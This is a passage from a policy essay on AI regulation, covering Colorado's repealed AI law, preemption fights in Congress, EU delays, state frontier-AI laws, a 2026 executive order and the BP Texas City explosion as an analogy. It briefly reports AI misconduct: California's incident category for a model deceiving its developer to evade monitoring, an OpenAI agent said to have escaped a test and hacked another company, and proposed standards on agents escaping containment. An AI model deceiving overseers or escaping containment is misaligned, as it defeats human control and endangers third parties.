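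An increase of 1% is probably much too high for large companies. The Reason Foundation cites an estimate of about $20,000 per company in the first year for complying with a similar California law. That is 1% of annual costs for a company that spends $2 million a year, but only 0.02% for one that spends $100 million. Besides doing the paperwork, a company might also have to give up a useful program or defend itself in court, but the larger company's total cost would have to be fifty times the cost of the paperwork to reach 1%.

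Colorado legislators tried and failed to soften the state's AI law in their regular 2025 session. Governor Polis then added it to the agenda of an August special session, which he had called mainly to close a $750 million budget shortfall, according to The Colorado Sun (2025). The session drew four competing bills on the AI law and more than 150 lobbyists, according to Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act*. A deal seemed close on Sunday night but had collapsed by Monday morning, so legislators only postponed the law until 30 June 2026.

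Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and the law's main author, blamed the technology industry. He said that consumer groups, educators, unions and other businesses had reached a compromise, which the industry rejected overnight, according to the Kiowa County Press. The Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, said the deal "fell short." If Rodriguez is right, the companies that sell AI rejected a revised law that ordinary employers were ready to accept. That would count against the spillover argument, which depends on the anger of ordinary employers.

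### The lawsuit and the replacement

On 9 April 2026 xAI sued to block Colorado's AI law. It argued that developing a model is an "expressive act" that the First Amendment protects, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. The Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case on 24 April. It alleged that the law violated the constitutional right to equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences between groups while allowing discrimination meant to increase diversity. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) notes that the department had never intervened in a case against a state AI law until then.

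Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked enforcement three days later. The court acted because legislators were likely to replace the law soon, as Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) explains. It did not decide whether the law was constitutional. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still counts this outcome as a victory for the department.

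A working group of companies, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts had negotiated the framework for a new law over the winter. The resulting bill, SB 26-189, passed the Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6, and Polis signed it on 14 May, less than two weeks after its introduction. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The comparison below draws on Arnold & Porter and on the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

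| Subject | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Duty of reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination | No separate duty, but existing discrimination law applies |
| Risk management policy, impact assessment and annual review | Yes | No |
| Notice that a company is using the technology | Yes | Yes |
| Rights after an unfavourable decision | Explanation, correction of data, and appeal to a human if feasible | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, and human review on request |
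| What developers must tell their customers | Uses, limits and training data, plus known risks of discrimination | Uses, limits and training data |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem |

Colorado's legislators mostly removed the duties that applied before anyone had suffered harm and kept those that help people afterwards. The removed duties included risk assessment and regular review, the parts of the 2024 law that most resemble a frontier rule. Officials and companies would have started gaining experience with them in 2026, so the repeal probably left the state less prepared for frontier regulation and people there with less protection against bias.

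Colorado's cheaper law did not end the dispute, which suggests that cost was not the only grievance. In a policy statement proposed in July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned that the new version "poses many of the same concerns" and that federal law may override it. Arnold & Porter report that the agency objects to the liability provisions, which it thinks pressure developers to alter their models' answers. This objection is to how Colorado fights discrimination, so it gives the FTC no reason to oppose frontier rules, which don't require developers to prevent bias.

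### From Colorado to Washington

The complaints about Colorado's AI law became an argument for federal action. In 2025 Polis supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws, even though he had signed one of the best known. Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reports that the Chamber used the Common Sense Institute's method to estimate that similar rules nationwide would eliminate 92,000 jobs by slowing investment by small businesses, and up to 713,000 if productivity fell by 1%.

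In February 2026, Evans, a Republican congressman from Colorado, and his colleague Nick Langworthy from New York wrote to the Commerce Secretary, whose department was preparing a list of burdensome state AI laws (Evans, 2026). They quoted the estimate of 40,000 lost jobs in Colorado and asked the department to list Colorado's law, New York City's rule on hiring software, and New York's frontier law, the RAISE Act.

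This letter is the most direct evidence of spillover. The two congressmen used an assumption about what a discrimination law might cost landlords and hospitals to help justify a request for federal action against a law on catastrophic risk. But they also wrote that the RAISE Act would slow innovation and make New York a regulator for the whole country, and they could have opposed it for those reasons even if Colorado had never passed its discrimination law.

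### The moratorium that lost 99–1

Congress first considered broad relief from state AI laws before any state had enacted a frontier law. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, rewrote the moratorium for the Senate as a condition on federal broadband funding. Senator Maria Cantwell, in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, argued that he was using $500 million in new money to put the whole $42.45 billion broadband programme at risk and force states to give up regulating AI. Cruz replied that the condition applied only to the new money.

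The moratorium did not distinguish between rules on hiring and rules on frontier models. SB 53 was still before the California legislature, and New York's governor had not yet signed the RAISE Act. If the moratorium had passed as the House wrote it, neither state could have enforced its frontier law until 2035.

Child-safety campaigners helped to defeat the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had worked for years on children's safety online, negotiated a compromise with Cruz. It cut the moratorium to five years and exempted state laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses, provided that these laws did not burden AI unduly. Child-safety groups feared that technology companies would use this proviso to attack the exempted laws. Blackburn abandoned the deal, warned that the moratorium could let technology companies go on exploiting children,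 and proposed to remove it from the bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so.

Fewer senators objected to the moratorium than the result suggests, since even Cruz voted to remove it once the deal had failed. Child-safety groups weren't solely responsible for its defeat, because many Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general also opposed it. But they influenced the senator whose change of mind ended it. If Congress had been voting on frontier rules alone, neither parents nor Tennessee's musicians would have had much reason to call their senators. This is the most direct form of the groundwork effect, in which state laws on present harms probably gave frontier rules more protection than supporters of those rules could have won on their own.

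### An executive order that spares child safety

This protection works only as long as the same bill threatens both kinds of law, which supporters of preemption seem to have learned. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* reports that President Trump issued an executive order on 11 December 2025, after they failed to add preemption to the annual defence bill earlier that month. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" ones, and it sought to withhold some broadband money from states that kept them. It also told White House advisers to draft a federal law that would override state laws.

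The draft law was to exempt state rules on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI. Tech Policy Press reports that David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, said the administration would not use the order's other powers against child-safety laws either. Frontier rules got no such exemption. ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) predicted that the administration would target transparency requirements as well as bias testing, and transparency is a large part of the states' frontier laws.

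The order cites Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination as its example of a bad law, claiming that the ban "may even force AI models to produce false results" (Federal Register, 2025). A draft that leaked in November had also attacked California's SB 53 as a burdensome law based on speculation about catastrophe, so someone in the administration had grouped frontier laws with laws like Colorado's. But the signed order names no frontier law.

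Officials were slow to name further targets. The Commerce Department's list was due on 11 March 2026, but the Washington Legal Foundation found that the department had still not published it by 22 June. By then the Justice Department had won its first case under the order, though that case was against Colorado's discrimination law rather than a frontier law.

The order also did not stop new frontier laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois followed in 2026. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging*, reports that the narrower bills replacing broad rules against bias included some meant to prevent an AI catastrophe. Before that, Texas had narrowed its bill to cover only intentional discrimination, and Virginia's governor had vetoed a bill in 2025 as burdensome. If anger at broad bias rules had made all AI regulation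 unacceptable to state politicians, frontier bills should have failed too.

### Two drafts in Congress

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its recommendations for a federal law, in what Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) describes as a four-page list of priorities. The same month Blackburn, who had done much to defeat the moratorium, published a draft bill that would override conflicting state laws, so she had evidently not opposed preemption as such in 2025.

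On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a more modest House draft that would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. The Washington Legal Foundation notes that the draft would not affect state laws on how people distribute and use AI systems, or general laws that also apply to AI.

The bill's effect would be nearly the reverse of what the spillover argument predicts. A landlord who resented Colorado's rules on tenant screening would get little or no relief, because those rules concern how AI is used. But the bill would probably suspend SB 53 and the RAISE Act for three years, though they cost the landlord nothing. It may still hurt frontier regulation, but it would do little for the businesses that complained about Colorado's rules.

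The draft would replace the state duties with federal ones. Large developers would have to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. If these duties were as strict as California's and a federal agency enforced them well, frontier regulation would lose little at first. But no state could tighten its rules in response to a new danger for three years, which is a long time in AI. A safety group complained that the plan does too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Anthropic, which would have to comply with these rules, has argued for narrow preemption that leaves states their authority wherever the text is ambiguous.

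By September, Senate negotiators were drafting a tougher bill. It would override state AI laws but also give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). None of the three state frontier laws includes a power to block models. In October, the Senate Commerce Committee's top Democrat, Cantwell, published a separate framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Congress has not enacted any of these proposals.

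Judging by the Senate draft, the backlash could even strengthen frontier rules. Companies that dislike dealing with fifty different state laws want Congress to override those laws, and legislators who worry about catastrophe can ask for federal frontier rules in return. Without the laws in Colorado and the states that imitated it, companies would have less reason to make this bargain. But Congress could override the state laws and still weaken the federal duties in the final negotiations, or the government could enforce those duties poorly.

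### Europe delays the rules on everyday uses

European companies asked for broad relief more openly. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus, BNP Paribas and the AI developer Mistral, asked the European Commission to suspend the AI Act for two years. Their letter covered the rules for both high-risk uses, such as hiring, and general-purpose models. As the spillover argument predicts, an aircraft manufacturer and a bank asked to suspend rules that mostly applied to other companies.

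The Commission refused to delay the general-purpose rules, which began to apply in August 2025. But that November it proposed delaying the high-risk rules as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. Their start would move from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI inside products that the EU already regulated, such as medical devices. Enforcement of the general-purpose rules would still begin in August 2026. The Commission also proposed extending the AI Office's supervision to products that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model.

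Cost was only part of the reason for delaying the high-risk rules. The technical standards that companies needed to comply with them were late, and several governments had not yet chosen the authorities to enforce them. For general-purpose models, the Commission already had a finished Code of Practice and an office to enforce the rules. Legislators also find it easier to postpone a duty that has not started than to suspend one companies are already carrying out. These practical differences may have protected the frontier duties more than any judgement that catastrophic risks deserved priority.

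Europe's general-purpose rules also had fewer opponents with a direct stake, because only a few dozen developers had to comply with them and most of the largest had signed the Code. Once the Commission had offered the banks and manufacturers a delay, they had little reason to keep opposing the general-purpose rules on Mistral's behalf.

### Opposition from AI developers

Frontier developers would have reasons to oppose frontier rules even if no state had ever regulated hiring software. OpenAI, Google and Meta objected to SB 1047 in the summer of 2024, before any company had to comply with Colorado's law. In 2025, the political fund Leading the Future chose as its first target Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York legislature. The fund's backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

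We can help distinguish this direct opposition from spillover by looking at who lobbies for a bill and what it covers. Under spillover, employers, banks and landlords should be among those lobbying, and the bill should remove the rules on everyday uses that annoyed them. If developers are mainly defending themselves, they should do most of the lobbying, and the bill should concentrate on models. The 2025 moratorium covered everything, which suggests spillover, but AI companies were among its main supporters. The House draft looks much more like the result of developers' own wishes. It also has an innocent explanation, because a model trained in one state reaches users in all fifty, and many people who want strict rules on frontier models would rather have them in federal law.

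The Colorado lawsuit shows how hard it can be to tell opposition to rules on present harms from opposition to frontier rules. xAI, which develops frontier models, sued over a law on biased decisions. A developer that wants a federal ban on state AI laws has good reason to draw attention to the most unpopular one, so complaints about Colorado may sometimes be a tactic of companies whose main concern is frontier rules. If so, the discrimination law gave a better argument and more allies to companies that were already opposed to frontier rules.

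So far that argument has not removed a frontier rule anywhere. Between August 2025 and October 2026, Colorado postponed and then gutted its law, and the EU delayed its rules on high-risk uses. In the same period, three states enacted frontier laws and the EU began to enforce its own frontier rules. Some of these laws might have been stricter without the backlash, but the pressure to weaken them came mostly from AI developers. In New York, for instance, developers and their investors lobbied against the RAISE Act, and the governor negotiated a weaker version before signing it.

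A law's effect on goodwill seems to depend more on how many companies it burdens and who will defend it than on whether it deals with present harms. Colorado's law would have reached most large employers in the state, but the people it protected would seldom have known that a program had treated them unfairly. A chatbot law applies to far fewer companies, and parents will fight for it. Laws like Colorado's gave supporters of preemption their best example, while child-safety laws helped defeat preemption in the Senate. If Congress exempts child safety from its next preemption bill, supporters of frontier rules will have to find other allies.

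## What brought about the existing rules on catastrophic risk?

No AI catastrophe preceded the American rules on catastrophic risk. California's law grew out of a bill that the governor had vetoed a year earlier, and New York and Illinois then adopted laws much like it. President Trump spent 2025 trying to remove AI rules, but in June 2026 he set up a voluntary programme for government access to the most capable models, after Anthropic had built a model so good at breaking into computers that the company limited its release. Some of the people and one of the agencies behind these rules came from work on present harms, but very little of the rules' text did.

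### California's veto and second attempt

California state senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 to prevent harms that had not yet happened. "We have a history with technology of waiting for harms to happen," he said, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. The attorney general could have sued developers over serious harm, and a new state Board of Frontier Models would have overseen them.

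The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data, which are the factors that use-based rules like Colorado's depend on. He added that in the previous 30 days he had signed "over a dozen" bills on "specific, known risks". Two bills he had recently signed protected performers from deepfakes, according to GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill*.

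Newsom's veto of a frontier AI bill looks more like present-harm regulation crowding out catastrophic-risk regulation than anything else in the American record. He judged the bill by the standards of present-harm laws, and he could cite many such laws to show that he was not neglecting AI. Legislators had passed both kinds of bill in the same session, so a lack of legislative time was not the problem.

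But his later decisions suggest that the objection about high-risk uses mattered less than it seemed to. A year later he signed SB 53, which also relies on a compute threshold and applies regardless of where a model is used. He also signed the companion chatbot law that autumn, so if present-harm laws had made a frontier law seem unnecessary in 2024, they should have done so in 2025 too. The more obvious difference between the two frontier bills is that SB 53 required much less of developers, several of which had fought the first bill.

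On the day of the veto, Newsom also recruited a group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to propose an alternative. In their June 2025 report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the experts wrote that AI capabilities had "rapidly improved" since the veto and called for more transparency and outside scrutiny, according to *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*. Wiener had introduced SB 53 that January as a modest bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. After the report, he added duties for frontier developers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) places the bill among several state efforts that moved away from liability and towards transparency, partly in response to the fight over SB 1047.

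### What California requires

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any operations used for later fine-tuning. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using their models inside the company. These summaries give California some information about models that have no customers yet. The EU's AI Act may not cover such models.

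Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death. The law recognises four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
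- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Late in the process, legislators limited some categories on this list to incidents that actually result in harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Although the law was written to anticipate disasters, an agent that escaped from a test and hacked another company, as OpenAI's did in 2026, would not count as a loss of control unless somebody was hurt. The developer might still have to report it under another category, for example if the agent had deceived the developer.

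The same round of amendments lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The EU's maximum of 3% would cost the same company $15 million. For the largest developers, the California fine is too small to matter much on its own, so the law will have to work mainly through publicity, whistleblowers and developers' fear of being caught in a false statement.

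### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had finished SB 53. The bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated both down by 90% before signing it that December. The law she signed then defined a critical harm as at least 100 deaths, compared with 50 in California's law, or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A final version, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, moved several definitions closer to California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

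New York kept some stricter features. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and members of the public can report one too. According to IRMI, an insurance research publisher, a report must state whether the incident involved a model in use inside the company. Large developers must file a disclosure statement every two years and pay for the office that supervises them. That office can also write new reporting rules, so New York can adapt part of its law without new legislation.

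Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. Its drafters took much of their law from the other two, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but they also required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an independent auditor each year to check their compliance. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that an early version of the RAISE Act also included audits, but legislators removed them.

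| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | September 2025 | December 2025, final version March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits and safety plans from January 2028 |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

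If Newsom had signed SB 1047, yearly audits would have begun in California two years before they will begin in Illinois. Whatever led to the veto, that delay is one of its downsides.

Because the three laws are similar, OpenAI, which fought SB 1047, now supports their shared approach as the basis for a national standard that it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, Dougherty (2026) reports, and a developer is unlikely to build a separate model for the rest. John Bailey, who examined the laws for the American Enterprise Institute, thinks mandatory transparency is the right place to start, because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. That is a reasonable argument for a first law but a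 weaker one for stopping there, since a company can fully disclose a plan that doesn't work.

### What frontier laws took from present-harm laws

Most of the text of the state frontier laws comes from earlier frontier bills and the leading developers' existing voluntary safety policies. Illinois copied California and New York, and all three responded in some way to SB 1047. The chatbot and deepfake laws contributed almost nothing to the wording. Wiener could have written much the same bill if California had never passed a deepfake law.

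Some of the people behind the laws on catastrophic risk had earlier worked on present harms. Sneha Revanur founded Encode Justice in 2020, while still at school, to oppose a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk assessments. The group's early concern was biased algorithms, but it later helped to promote SB 1047, the state's first major frontier AI bill. When Newsom vetoed the bill, Encode Justice, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Economic Security California Action issued a joint statement of disappointment, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Encode Justice went on to co-sponsor SB 53. In New York, Andrew Gounardes, the RAISE Act's Senate sponsor, had earlier sponsored the state's 2024 law against addictive social media feeds for children.

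This is modest support for the groundwork effect. A legislator who wants to regulate technology companies may take up several causes, so Gounardes might have sponsored the RAISE Act even if his earlier bill had failed. But a campaign group needs members and some legislative experience, and Encode Justice had gained both before frontier models became a political issue.

New York's choice of regulator is a clearer case. The state put its new AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which in 2024 had told insurers to check that their AI systems did not discriminate unfairly. State officials said they chose the department partly for its experience with complex, high-risk industries. California chose its Office of Emergency Services, which had experience with disasters, mostly earthquakes, floods and wildfires, but no comparable record with AI companies.

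Present-harm laws may also help protect frontier rules from political attack. R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion*, which opposes both kinds of law, says states are pairing frontier duties with child-safety rules to get around President Trump's December 2025 order, which exempted child safety. If the tactic works, it will extend the protection that child-safety campaigners gave frontier rules in 2025. But the administration could still attack only the frontier provisions of such a law.

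Illinois's frontier AI law may restrict action on present harms. It reserves AI regulation to the state and overrides local rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). If courts read that provision broadly, Chicago will not be able to copy New York City's rule on hiring software. People who worry that attention to catastrophic risks distracts from present harms have usually pointed to headlines and summits, but a provision like this could set back work on present harms for longer.

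### Claude Mythos and the June 2026 order

In 2025 the federal government was moving away from frontier regulation. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order, which had required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. In February Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. The administration made one exception in its AI Action Plan that July, which called for the government to evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

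In April 2026 Anthropic announced it was limiting the release of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* describes this as the development that most alarmed officials in Washington. The following month several companies, including Google and Microsoft, agreed to give the government access to their models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

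Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May but called off the ceremony, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Trump said he worried the order would hold American companies back in the race with China. The version he signed on 2 June gave the government up to 30 days to review a model, down from 90 in the abandoned version.

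The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has agencies develop classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The partners use their early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Under the order, the 30 days end when the partners receive the model, although press reports have often described them as running up to public release.

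All of this is voluntary. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or approval before release. That clause limits what officials can do under the order, but Congress could still create a licensing system.

Even so, this was a large change for an administration whose officials had drafted an attack on SB 53 the previous autumn. Consumer harm explains very little of the change. No family's lawsuit led to the order, and the order's text does not mention chatbots, children or bias. Laws on present harms seem to have played no part in the decision to act or in the choice of agencies, which came mainly from national security and finance.

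### The bills in Congress

The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and four other members of the House introduced on 23 July 2026. They separated it from the Great American AI Act, a much broader package (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). One of its Republican sponsors, Erin Houchin of Indiana, had introduced a bill on children's use of chatbots the year before, so here too the same legislator sponsored both kinds of law.

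The FRONTIER Act resembles the state laws but would go further. It uses the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations, which officials could change as the technology develops. Large developers would publish and follow a plan covering catastrophic risks, model-weight security and release decisions. The very largest would also hire auditors licensed by the Commerce Department to examine their safety work continually (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). State attorneys general could choose to receive the incident reports.

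The attack on Hugging Face soon led Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, to ask for new language in the FRONTIER Act on keeping models contained and for a committee vote in September, according to Kelley (2026) in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Bills on present harms and frontier bills could compete for time in such a queue, although a full calendar in an election year would slow both.

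Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of 7 October proposes a stricter rule, under which a developer could not release a covered model until an independent audit had confirmed that it met federal safety standards. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), the standards would cover weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, AI that improves itself and agents that escape from secure tests. The framework is a statement of principles, so Congress has no text to vote on yet.

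Cantwell also included protections for children, support for workers and human oversight of important decisions. Obernolte and Trahan had instead separated frontier rules from a larger package. Broadening a bill gives more voters a reason to care about it, but also gives more industries a reason to oppose it. The 2025 moratorium fight supports Cantwell's approach, while Colorado's experience supports the House sponsors' narrower one. Adding child safety to a frontier bill would therefore probably carry much less political risk than adding broad rules on automated decisions.

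### Did capability move governments more than victims did?

The Mythos announcement led to a presidential order in about two months, but consumer harm has also produced quick responses. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in late August 2025, and about two weeks later the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to hand over information about their companion chatbots. Those orders were compulsory, unlike the presidential order Trump signed in June 2026. Congress has also passed a law against intimate deepfakes, while its bills on frontier AI are still pending.

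Mythos changed the administration's mind about frontier models, which chatbot deaths had not done. But capability alone may not have been enough. In 2025, companies' tests could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. No comparable order followed, although a pandemic could kill far more people than most cyberattacks. One explanation is that a working attack on real software is much harder to dismiss than an inconclusive test. Agencies can check a software flaw themselves and then have to fix it. The government also already had large organisations responsible for defending computer networks, so it knew whom to put in charge.

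The capability theory explains the state laws less well. California's experts cited rapid progress, and Mythos was in the news by the time Illinois acted. But Wiener had been pursuing frontier rules since before the veto, New York's legislature acted ten months before Mythos, and each state could draw on work others had already done. Having a bill ready that the largest companies could tolerate probably mattered more than any single model.

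The difference in origin also affects what the rules cover. California's legislators were not reacting to one event, and their definition of catastrophic risk includes biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The federal order followed a demonstration of hacking, and its tests measure only hacking. Under the order, the National Security Agency would have no reason to designate a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen but is mediocre at finding software flaws, so the developer would not be asked for those 30 days.

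## Can a good record on everyday safety hide a growing risk of disaster?

Officials who test an AI model only for hacking learn nothing about whether it could help someone make a pathogen. Managers at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, made a similar mistake. They judged the refinery's safety mainly by how often workers got hurt in ordinary accidents. That rate had been improving when an explosion on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. Two long investigations later published what BP's managers had known and what the company had paid them to improve, so the case is unusually good evidence on whether attention to everyday harms can crowd out attention to catastrophic ones.

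### The explosion

According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the accident happened while operators were restarting a unit that made high-octane ingredients for petrol. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without draining any. The liquid in the tower was normally six and a half feet deep. By 1 p.m. it was 158 feet deep, but a miscalibrated instrument showed less than nine feet and falling, and one of the two high-level alarms never sounded.

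Twenty minutes later the tower had overflowed. The weight of liquid in an overhead pipe forced open three emergency valves, which released the liquid into a drum with a tall chimney. The design dated from the 1950s, and no owner of the refinery had connected the chimney to a flare, which would have burned the vapour safely. Liquid shot out of the top and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. All 15 of the dead were contractors working in or around temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the drum.

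### What the managers were counting

Engineers distinguish between personal safety, which means preventing everyday injuries such as falls, and process safety, which means preventing rare, large accidents such as explosions. In 2003 and 2004, half of the staff bonus at the BP refinery depended on costs and a tenth on safety. The only safety measure was the rate of recordable injuries, so the safety part of the bonus rewarded personal safety.

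In March 2004 a ruptured pipe at BP's Texas City refinery started a fire that did $30 million of damage. In July the refinery's managers told a visiting BP executive that its injury rate was the "best ever". In September hot water and steam killed two workers. Consultants who surveyed the staff that winter found an exceptional fear of catastrophe, and workers thought their managers were "too worried about seat belts". A business plan dated 15 March 2005 warned that someone would probably be killed at the refinery within 12 to 18 months. On 17 March, six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance so far that year might be the best ever.

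BP also had safety figures that were getting worse. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually known as the Baker Panel, found that the refinery had recorded 399 leaks and similar releases in 2002, 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004. BP did not include these figures in the contracts that set managers' pay. In 2003, the refinery also stopped counting the completion of process safety repairs and other follow-up tasks towards bonuses. The share of these tasks completed fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the refinery's process safety manager linked the decline to the change in bonuses.

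The strongest evidence of crowding out is a BP vice-president's statement to investigators that senior executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because injury rates had improved. Such direct testimony about what would have happened otherwise is rare, but the vice-president gave it after the disaster, when executives had reason to blame a misleading statistic.

The government made a similar mistake. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety in the United States, concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that this left less attention for rare disasters. OSHA had required refineries to manage process safety since 1992, and after the explosion it found 301 serious, wilful violations at Texas City. The board (2007) said that a required study of the tower's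 emergency valves was 13 years overdue, and that the accident probably would not have happened if BP had followed the rules thoroughly. A law meant to prevent disasters can therefore leave people unprotected if inspectors focus on other risks.

Cost-cutting is a competing explanation. The refinery's capital spending fell by 84% between 1992 and 2000, first under Amoco and then under BP. In 1999 BP ordered its refineries to cut costs by a quarter, and in late 2004 it asked for another cut of the same size. Under this pressure, managers would probably have neglected maintenance even without a campaign against falls. The good injury figures seem to have mattered mostly because they made the cuts look harmless.

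### Why a falling injury rate was no reassurance

Companies calculate the injury rate as follows:

injury rate = recordable injuries × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

A hundred full-time employees work about 200,000 hours a year, so the result is the number of injuries per 100 workers.

Suppose a refinery's workers put in 4 million hours a year and suffer 40 recordable injuries, a rate of 2 injuries per 200,000 hours worked. The company then buys better gloves, repairs its handrails and trains its drivers, and the next year it has 20 injuries and a rate of 1. That year it also cuts its maintenance crew, and the number of overdue tests on alarms, gauges and emergency valves rises from 100 to 200. The injury rate doesn't reflect the overdue tests because it is calculated only from injuries and hours worked.

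Meanwhile, the risk of an explosion may have much more than doubled. Suppose an overfilled tower explodes only if three safeguards fail together, and each has a 1% chance of being broken. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is one in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). If neglect raises each chance to 2%, the combined chance rises to eight in a million. If one budget cut leaves all three without maintenance, their failures are no longer independent and the risk could be far higher. Before the Texas City start-up, managers knew that the tower's level gauge, a backup gauge and a pressure valve were faulty.

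Even a disaster can have little effect on the injury rate. OSHA's rate excludes deaths, so the 15 deaths at Texas City would not have raised it.

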